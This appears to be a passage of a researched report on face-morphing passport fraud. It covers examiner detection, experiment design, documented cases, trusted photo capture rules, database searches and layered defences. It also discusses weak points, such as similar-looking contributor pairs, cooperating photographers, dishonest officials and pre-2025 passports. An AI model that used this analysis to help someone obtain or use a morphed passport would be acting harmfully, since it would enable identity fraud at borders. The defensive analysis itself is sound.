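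Portraits in such experiments can also vary in pose, hair and background, which gives a generator more chances to make mistakes, while a passport photo shows a neutral face against a plain background. If anything, the results on synthetic faces therefore overstate how well people would spot morphs. But an examiner may have a trusted photo or a live face for comparison, which the participants did not.

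### What an examiner can still use

Even a flawless morph can't show both people accurately if, for example, the accomplice has a mole on the left cheek and the impostor doesn't. Zang and colleagues found with twins that face recognition software makes little use of such marks, so a morph can pass the software and still get a mole wrong. A generator that works only from embeddings may leave the mole out altogether.

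Forensic face examiners are well placed to notice this. They compare faces feature by feature more than ordinary viewers do, according to *Information sampling differences supporting superior face identity processing ability*. But case handlers at a passport counter usually do only a basic comparison, and forensic examiners work in central units that receive few of the photos.

A mark that appears in the photo but not on the traveller's face is also stronger evidence of fraud than one that appears only on the face, because a traveller can easily have acquired a scar since the photo was taken. But moles can be removed, and a faint one may be lost when the photo is compressed to the small file on the chip. An examiner who treated every discrepancy as fraud would stop many honest people.

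Ears help mainly at the border. Some landmark morphs place the blended inner face into one contributor's head and hair. If that contributor is the accomplice, the ears in the photo match the person applying at the counter but not the impostor who later travels. The border guard can't compare ears if hair covers them in the photo or on the traveller.

The usefulness of an interview doesn't depend on the quality of the image. Godage and colleagues list basic interviews among the duties of both border guards and case handlers, and longer interviews among those of more specialised staff. An interview is a weak test when the accomplice applies for the document, because they are using their own name and can answer truthfully about nearly everything except the photo. At the border, the impostor has to answer as somebody else, unless they use an automated gate, where nobody asks questions. A guard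 who asks about a previous trip or a place of birth may therefore expose an impostor whose photo is perfect, provided the impostor hasn't prepared and the guard has a reason to ask.

No one knows how much these advantages help against good morphs. Most experiments on morphs gave people a still picture, and even in the live test on the Lincoln campus, participants were not asked to look for marks or question the person.

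### The missing experiment

A useful experiment would need to separate two things that the 2019 doubt runs together, namely how close a morph is to the ideal and how clean it looks. Closeness is easy to measure. With the earlier notation, the excess angle of a morph is

e = max[θ(p, m), θ(q, m)] − φ/2.

For two people 80 degrees apart, a morph that lies 44 degrees from one and 47 from the other has an excess angle of 7 degrees, while an ideal morph lies 40 degrees from each and has an excess of zero. Since every recogniser has its own sphere, researchers should average the excess angle over several recognisers. They could then prepare clean and flawed morphs at each level of excess, including both one-sided and even ones. If examiners caught fewer morphs as the excess angle fell, even among equally clean images, the worry of Andrews and colleagues would be justified as they stated it. If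 only cleanness mattered, the threat would come from cleaner images rather than better embeddings.

Nichols, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022), in *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations*, describe a standard way to analyse such results. Experimenters show a signal at five to nine strengths in random order and fit a curve to the answers:

P(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(x).

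Here x would be the strength of the visible flaws or, in a separate analysis, the excess angle. F rises from 0 to 1 as x increases, γ is the share of images people flag when there is nothing to see, and λ is the share of obvious cases they miss through inattention. The curve would show how good a morph has to be before examiners flag it no more often than a genuine photo.

Some of the genuine photos should be untouched, and others should go through the same generator as the morphs, but with only one person's identity. If examiners flagged these generated photos as often as the morphs, they would be noticing traces of the generator rather than signs of a second person. Unaltered photos of lookalikes would test the opposite case, where two people look alike but there is no manipulation to find.

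Participants should include case handlers, border guards, forensic face examiners and super-recognisers, with members of the public for comparison. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used all of a seven-point scale from "different" to "same", while super-recognisers tended to choose the more confident answers at either end. Graded answers would capture this difference, which a yes or no would hide, and would also show whether an examiner approved a morph despite having doubts. This matters if an office can send doubtful cases for a second opinion.

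All participants should do the matching task first, before they hear about morphs, because they can't forget a warning once they've had it. Each morph has to appear with both of its contributors, so that the experiment measures how often both would get through. Participants can then do the detection task, with and without a trusted photo. Makrushin, Neubert and Dittmann built a border control simulation that could be a starting point. A later version by Makrushin's team included short videos of travellers turning their heads, which would let participants check ears and marks.

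The experiment has to be large mainly because morphs must be rare in it. If one photo in 100 is a morph, an examiner who judges 1,000 photos sees ten morphs, and at 20 seconds per photo this takes about five and a half hours. With 200 examiners, the experiment would collect 2,000 judgements of morphs, or 400 for each of five quality levels. That is enough to estimate each catch rate to within about five percentage points, though the estimates would be somewhat less precise because each examiner's answers are related. A second group should see equal numbers of morphs and genuine photos, to show how much rarity changes the results. Morphs are probably much rarer than one in 100 in real applications. An agency could come closer to real conditions by adding test morphs to its ordinary queue and withdrawing them before anyone issues a passport.

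Detection software should be tested on the same images as people. In Godage and colleagues' test with retouched blends, one differential detector missed no morphs and wrongly flagged 4% to 6% of genuine photos, while people missed more than a third of the morphs. The gap was smaller on single images. Two detectors had a d′ of roughly 0.7 to 1.1, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 for the professionals, but one of the detectors wrongly flagged over three quarters of the genuine photos. Near-ideal morphs from an unfamiliar generator might shift the comparison in favor of either people or software.

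Finally, some examiners should see the detector's score before they decide, because combining people with software raised accuracy in the tests by Ibsen and colleagues. Morphs that the detector misses would be the hardest test, because an examiner who trusts the score might ignore a mole that is in the wrong place.

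## Known cases and the procedures that keep morphs out

Morphs have turned up in real passports since at least 2013. The best-documented cases were discovered through an alert guard or a confession, not a morph detector.

### How the known cases came to light

German Federal Police found the first known case in 2013, according to the white paper *Facial morphing* (2019). Someone presented a British passport with a morph laminated over the original photo. This was a conventional forgery of the printed page, and the chip presumably still held the real owner's photo. By 2019, at least four European countries had reported more serious cases, in which a genuine passport was issued with a morph.

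Activists have also used morphs as a protest. Vice's *German Art Activists Get Passport Using Digitally Altered Photo of Two Women* describes how a member of the German art collective Peng! applied for a passport in Berlin in 2018 with a photo that was half her own face and half that of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief. Officials never mentioned fraud and issued the passport. The public found out because Peng! announced it. The interior ministry replied that a single case did not undermine the integrity of German passports. The stunt showed that an issuing office would accept a morph, but it didn't test whether the other person could travel on the passport.

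Criminals sold Albanians a package of a Slovenian passport and a route to Canada via Vienna and Warsaw. The passport belonged to a real Slovenian, and its photo was a morph of that person and the buyer, according to Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport*. Matjaž Torkar of the Slovenian police told a 2022 conference that customers paid 15,000 to 30,000 euros and hoped to get refugee status in Canada, Biometric Update reported. In 2020, several of them passed through automated gates for the same flight before a Polish border guard noticed one of them.

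The number of such cases Slovenia found is less clear. *Face Image Morphing* (Busch, 2022) reports more than 40 at Ljubljana airport in 12 months, citing a talk Torkar gave in September 2021. *A Methodology for Detecting Face Morphing Using One-to-Many Face Recognition Algorithms* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka) reports more than 40 since 2020, citing a talk he gave in November 2022. Either the police found few new cases in the second year or somebody repeated the old total. NIST's conference programme links to neither slides nor a recording of the 2022 talk, so the public has these figures only second-hand.

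Australia's experience, often listed with these cases, involves an app that travellers use to photograph themselves and their passports when they apply for permission to visit. In *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection*, Prince shows that staff at the Department of Home Affairs found pictures of screens and posters, a digital moustache, and some more sophisticated images sent from software that imitates a phone among the "live" photos. In several of the sophisticated images, the middle of the traveller's face seemed to sit in the head of the same man in a yellow shirt. Prince suspects morphing but cannot confirm it without the original pictures. He thinks the purpose was to pass the app's quality checks while still matching the passport, and that in most cases travel agents were taking a shortcut for paying customers. If so, those agents were not trying to help people share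 an identity.

### Why the cases give no rate

Ngan and Grother call the prevalence of morphs unknown. Nobody knows what share of morphs are caught, so the number of detected cases doesn't show how many are in use. There were about 80 Slovenian morphs if border guards caught half of them, and about 4,000 if they caught one in a hundred. Once police have learned the route and the type of passport, they will also find more cases there, even if morphs are equally common elsewhere.

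The published totals are hard to reconcile:

- Science Norway reports that border inspectors around Europe had found over 1,000 passports with morphs.
- The EU research project iMARS surveyed 20 agencies in 19 countries. About half had never found a morph and the other half had found between one and five, according to Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing*. That is at most about 50 cases in total, hardly more than one Slovenian airport found in a year.
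- In a survey at a NIST conference, ten of 112 respondents said they had seen more than 200 morphing incidents in 2024, and another six had seen at least 50, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*. If no two respondents counted the same incidents, that makes over 2,300 in one year.

The surveys probably reached different kinds of people, who may have defined an incident differently. Some conference respondents may have counted attempts against an app like Australia's. At the workshop covered in the same article, Christoph Busch, a biometrics professor in Norway, said the question of how common morphs are "is impossible to answer".

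Agencies could estimate the total number of morphs by running two separate checks on the same travellers. Suppose guards find 30 morphs, a detector finds 40, and 10 are on both lists. The detector has then caught a third of the guards' morphs. If it catches a third of all morphs, there are about 120 in total (30 × 40 / 10). But guards and detectors may both catch the crude morphs and miss the good ones, in which case the two lists would overlap too much and the estimate would be too low.

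Prince's department also reviews a sample of the applications that its software has passed, which can reveal attacks the software misses.

### Four ways to control the photograph

Trusted capture works earlier in the process, by taking away the applicant's chance to submit a morph. Its forms differ in who supervises the photo and who controls the equipment.

Ngan and Grother most trust an attended live photo, which is taken in person under staff supervision. An accomplice can't easily show the camera a picture of someone else's face while an official is watching. The method depends on the official's honesty and attention, and some applicants have to travel a long way.

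Certified photographers can reduce the need to travel. Ngan and Grother say these photographers should be trained and vetted, and should send the photo securely and directly to the issuing agency. Secure transmission protects the file only after the photographer sends it, so a dishonest photographer can alter the photo first. A thief with the photographer's login might also be able to send an altered photo.

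A locked photo booth takes the picture without a photographer and sends it straight to the agency, with cryptographic protection so that nobody can swap the file on the way. But if no one is watching, an applicant could hold up a tablet that displays a morph. The booth therefore needs software that detects such presentation attacks, in which someone presents a picture or mask to the camera instead of a live face.

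Secured phone apps are the most convenient option but the hardest to trust, because the applicant owns the camera. Besides presentation attacks, an app has to withstand injection attacks, in which the attacker feeds a prepared image into the data stream as though it came from the camera. People have already tried this with imitation phones to get Australian visas, which are worth much less to a criminal than a passport. *The iMARS Project* (Ong-de Jong, 2025), a presentation from the Dutch interior ministry, recommends supervised digital photos and advises against enrolment by phone until the technology is mature and secure.

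### Germany's rule of 2025

Germany used to accept paper photos but now requires a form of trusted capture. The requirement comes from an act of 3 December 2020 on the security of passports and identity documents, whose photo rules took effect on 1 May 2025. The German Federal Government's *Effectively preventing manipulation* gives face morphing as an example of what the law should prevent.

Applicants in Germany can now have their photo taken at the issuing office or by a photographer who sends it through a secure cloud service, according to the German Federal Ministry of the Interior's *Current topics of Federal Ministry of the Interior*. The photographer gives the applicant a printed code, which the office uses to download the photo. A notice from the municipality of Stockstadt (2025) states that the rule excludes photos people take themselves, photo apps, and booths outside the offices.

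Taking the photo on site is a fairly strong safeguard. Biometric Update reports that the state printer's device, installed at about 5,500 locations, records up to 30 images in one second, picks the best and checks for presentation attacks. Staff must be able to observe such devices at all times. One supplier complained that this requirement ruled out many lobbies and waiting rooms, but without it applicants could take their photos unsupervised.

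The photographer route is weaker. The interior ministry considered checking photographers for security concerns when they registered, but dropped the idea to avoid placing a whole trade under suspicion, as it explained in a draft of the detailed rules, *Verordnung zur Änderung der Personalausweisverordnung, der Passverordnung, der Aufenthaltsverordnung sowie weiterer Vorschriften* (2023). The draft instead required reliable identification of photographers and their staff, and excluded anyone found to have sent a manipulated photo. That makes a dishonest photographer traceable, but only after somebody has noticed a morph. An accomplice needs only one photo business that will cooperate, and more than 3,200 had registered by the time the rule began, according to heise online's *Digital photos only*.

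Biometric Update reports that by August 2025, offices were taking roughly half of the photos on site. The rest came from a digital camera, a scan or the cloud. Scans should have been rare by then, because the last exceptions for paper photos inside Germany ended on 31 July. The 2023 draft also allowed paper photos in exceptional cases at German missions abroad, and a photo guide from the German Embassy Vienna still allows conventional prints where the rules permit them.

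EU law has been less demanding. Busch pointed out in 2022 that the EU's 2019 regulation on identity cards (2019/1157) only invited member states to consider live enrolment. Suppliers of live-capture equipment have customers in Sweden, Switzerland, Lithuania, Estonia and Denmark, but those countries don't necessarily require every applicant to use it. Estonia was among the countries that accepted uploaded photos for renewals in 2020.

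### The passports already in circulation

A new photo rule does nothing to passports that people already hold. A German who handed in a paper photo at the end of July 2025 could have received a passport valid until the second half of 2035. If a country issues equal numbers of ten-year passports every year, the share of valid passports that predate a switch is

1 − t/10,

where t is the number of years since the switch. For Germany's rule, that gives about 84% in December 2026 and 50% in May 2030. Documents with shorter validity would disappear sooner, but a criminal group that saw the rule coming could have obtained morphs just before the deadline.

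A border agency should therefore check the date of issue as well as the country. Ngan and Grother suggest that gates skip morph detection for countries with live enrolment. For German passports, this would be safe only if they were issued after the switch and the gate could identify photos taken by the office itself.

Trusted photos can also expose old morphs. When the accomplice comes to renew, the office takes a live photo and can compare it with the morph on file. By then the passport has worked for ten years, and the accomplice can still avoid the comparison by letting it lapse. The chance of catching morphs at renewal gives agencies a good reason to keep old photos where the law allows it, and to run differential detection in reverse, using the new photo as the trusted one to check the old.

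### Searching the photo database

An agency that still accepts supplied photos can search each one against its past applicants. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2022) tested this in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4A* with a database of 1.6 million people and eight recognisers. The search returns the most similar people, and the two highest scores help distinguish a morph from an honest photo. For an honest renewal, the applicant's earlier photo should come first with a very high score, and a stranger second with a low one. For a morph, the top score should be somewhat lower. If the other contributor is also in the database, the second score should be unusually high.

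Ngan and colleagues trained a small neural network on these pairs of scores. The table gives the results for the best recogniser in each situation.

| Situation | Morphs caught at 0.1% false detections | Morphs caught at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal, several earlier photos on file | 83% | 98% |
| Renewal, one earlier photo of each contributor | 74% | 92% |
| Renewal, one earlier photo of the applicant only | 65% | 77% |
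| First application, neither person on file | 0.2% | not given |

The results for renewals are good enough to be useful. If the invented passport office's 10,000 daily applications were all renewals, a search that performed as in the top row would flag about eight of the day's ten morphs and about ten honest applicants. The search is nearly worthless for first applications, since flagging 0.1% of photos at random would catch 0.1% of morphs.

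The Slovenian scheme would fall in one of the two bottom rows, because an Albanian customer would not normally be in Slovenia's passport database. The result in the third row also depends heavily on the recogniser. When the only earlier photo was one of the applicant, the best recogniser's scores caught 65% of morphs at the stricter setting, the second best 29% and the worst 6%.

These figures may be too optimistic for real use. Ngan and colleagues trained and tested on even blends made with the same software, and they recommend further tests on other kinds of morph. A blend weighted toward the applicant would lower the top score less. Uwe Seidel of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office told the October 2025 workshop that 30% of another person's features can be enough for a match, according to Biometric Update. Ageing also increased the overlap between scores for honest applicants and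 those for morphs when the earlier photos were five to ten years old, the usual gap at a renewal.

The method also depends on the earlier photos being genuine. If the accomplice's last passport had a morph of the same two people, a new morph would match it well and the application would look like an ordinary renewal.

### Fingerprints and iris scans

Some passports hold fingerprints or iris images as well as a photo. Passport offices often collect these in person, so Ngan and Grother consider manipulation much less likely. In a normal morphing attack, the fingerprints in the chip are the accomplice's, so the impostor may match the photo but fail a fingerprint check at the border.

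This check doesn't depend on the quality of the morph, and it also works against lookalikes and identical twins, whose fingerprints differ. According to Biometric Update, Ngan told the May 2026 workshop that checking several biometrics, as Singapore's Changi Airport does, could be effective against morphs. The Dutch presentation also recommends collecting several biometrics.

Fingerprints or iris images can help only if the document contains them and the border agency reads them, which a gate that compares only faces does not do. Some honest travellers have worn or injured fingers, and if staff go back to the photo in those cases, an impostor can claim the same problem.

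Collecting fingerprints by phone would bring back some of the weaknesses of supplied photos. According to NIST slides from 2025, contactless prints photographed with a phone are open to presentation, injection and morphing attacks.

### What staff do after an alarm

Ngan and Grother set out separate steps for investigating an application photo and a traveller at the border.

When single-image detection flags an application photo, staff first look for visible flaws and, if the applicant sent a file, check its metadata. The recorded date, place or editing program may contradict the applicant's account, although a careful attacker will have changed them. For a renewal, staff then compare the new photo with every earlier one, using differential detection, an ordinary face recogniser and their own eyes. They can also search the whole database. Finally, they reject the application, keep the evidence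 and ask for a new trusted photo, preferably taken live.

Because of the last step, the office doesn't have to prove that the photo is a morph. An honest applicant loses some time but gets a passport with a good photo, while an accomplice gets one that is much less useful to the impostor. But an office that stops there may never identify the other person or learn how common morphs are.

At the border, staff send the traveller to a second inspection and take a new, high-quality photo. They now have three pictures: the passport photo M, the first border photo X and the new photo Y. Ngan and Grother recommend comparing all three pairs with a recogniser. The score for X and Y should be the highest, since both show the same person on the same day, and M should match the better photo Y more closely than it matches X.

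That order doesn't clear the traveller, because it would usually be the same for an impostor. How well M matches Y is more informative. In an invented example, the passport photo is 52 degrees from an honest traveller's first border photo and 40 degrees from the new one, so bad lighting explains much of the first alarm. For an impostor, the angles are 66 and 62 degrees, so a better camera has hardly improved the match. If the passport is only two years old, ageing is unlikely to explain the impostor's angles, and a morph becomes a serious possibility. The same angles would be much weaker evidence of a morph if the passport were ten years old.

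Surgery or an injury can also lower the score, so staff need to compare scars, moles and ears and ask the traveller about differences. Ngan and Grother discuss fingerprints separately from these steps, but if the passport contains them, checking them would often be the quickest way to resolve the case.

### Do the layers add up?

Ngan and Grother suggest that a passport agency combine a database search, comparison with earlier photos, single-image detection and differential detection. If four checks each missed 30% of morphs and failed independently, fewer than 1% would get past all of them (0.3⁴ = 0.8%). But the failures may not be independent, and if the same morphs defeated every check, 30% would still get through.

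Recognisers tend to accept the same morphs. To prepare their database test, Ngan and colleagues made 40,799 morphs and tried them on several recognisers at a false match rate of 0.1%. For both contributors, 52% of the morphs were accepted by every recogniser. The Arc2Morph experiments described earlier allow a rough check of whether recognisers fail independently. On the synthetic faces, the best landmark morphs fooled the three commercial recognisers about 85% of the time on average. If the three had failed independently, at most 61% of these morphs would have fooled all of them, but 74% did.

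One likely cause is the resemblance between the two contributors, which makes a morph harder for officers, recognisers and differential detectors to catch. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an attacker faces three checks that all compare faces. Each misses 10% of morphs made from ordinary pairs and 80% of morphs made from very similar pairs, and a fifth of the morphs are made from very similar pairs.

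- Each check misses 24% of morphs overall, so someone who assumed independence would expect 1.4% to pass all three.
- In fact, about 10% pass, nearly all of them morphs of similar pairs.
- If the attackers choose only similar pairs, 51% pass.
- A fingerprint check that missed 5% of impostors, regardless of their faces, would cut that 51% to under 3%.

A fourth face comparison would have left 41%, so an agency with money for one more layer should usually choose one that doesn't look at the face again. Even a mediocre detector can be useful alongside other kinds of checks. Ricardo Neisse argues in Biometric Update's *Better policy, not just innovation, will protect against biometric morph attacks* that a detector whose error rates seem too high may still help border guards who combine its alarm with other signs of risk.

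The next table compares the defences against each way an impostor might try to get in. The comparison is a judgement based on the evidence above, and the last column assumes that the chip holds fingerprints and that the border checks them.

| Way in | Attended live photo at issue | Database search at issue | Differential detection at the border | Fingerprints at the border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
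| Morph submitted for a renewal | Prevents it | Catches many | Catches many | Should stop it |
| Morph submitted for a first passport | Prevents it | Almost useless | Catches many | Should stop it |
| Morph in a passport issued before the switch | Too late | Too late until renewal | Catches many | Should stop it |
| Morph in a passport from a less careful country | No effect | Depends on that country | Catches many | Should stop it |
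| Genuine photo of a lookalike or twin | No effect | Little help | Unreliable | Should stop it |

Only the fingerprint check covers every row, and only under those two assumptions. Morphs in other countries' passports are the hardest for a single government to stop. Even if a country photographs all its own citizens, it still has to admit travellers with passports from countries that accept supplied photos. Criminals can choose which country issues the passport, as the Slovenian scheme's customers did. Weak identity documents at home are a similar problem, since morphs can also get into passports through other ID systems, according to the same Biometric Update article.

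Twins and lookalikes would still be a problem even if every country switched to live photos. *Challenges for Face Recognition* (Busch, 2025) estimates that identical twins make up about 0.75% of newborns in the United States. Most of them have no criminal sibling, and an impostor without a twin would have to find a willing lookalike. This is much harder than morphing, but the gallery-search experiments suggest that large organisations could still search for one.

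Dishonest staff can defeat several safeguards at once. A photographer who sends a morph leaves the fingerprints and the border checks intact, but an official who controls the whole application could enrol the impostor's own face and fingerprints under the accomplice's name. Every comparison at the border would then succeed, and a detector would have no morph to find. The agency's best chance of noticing would be to compare the new photo with the accomplice's earlier one, if its records still held it.
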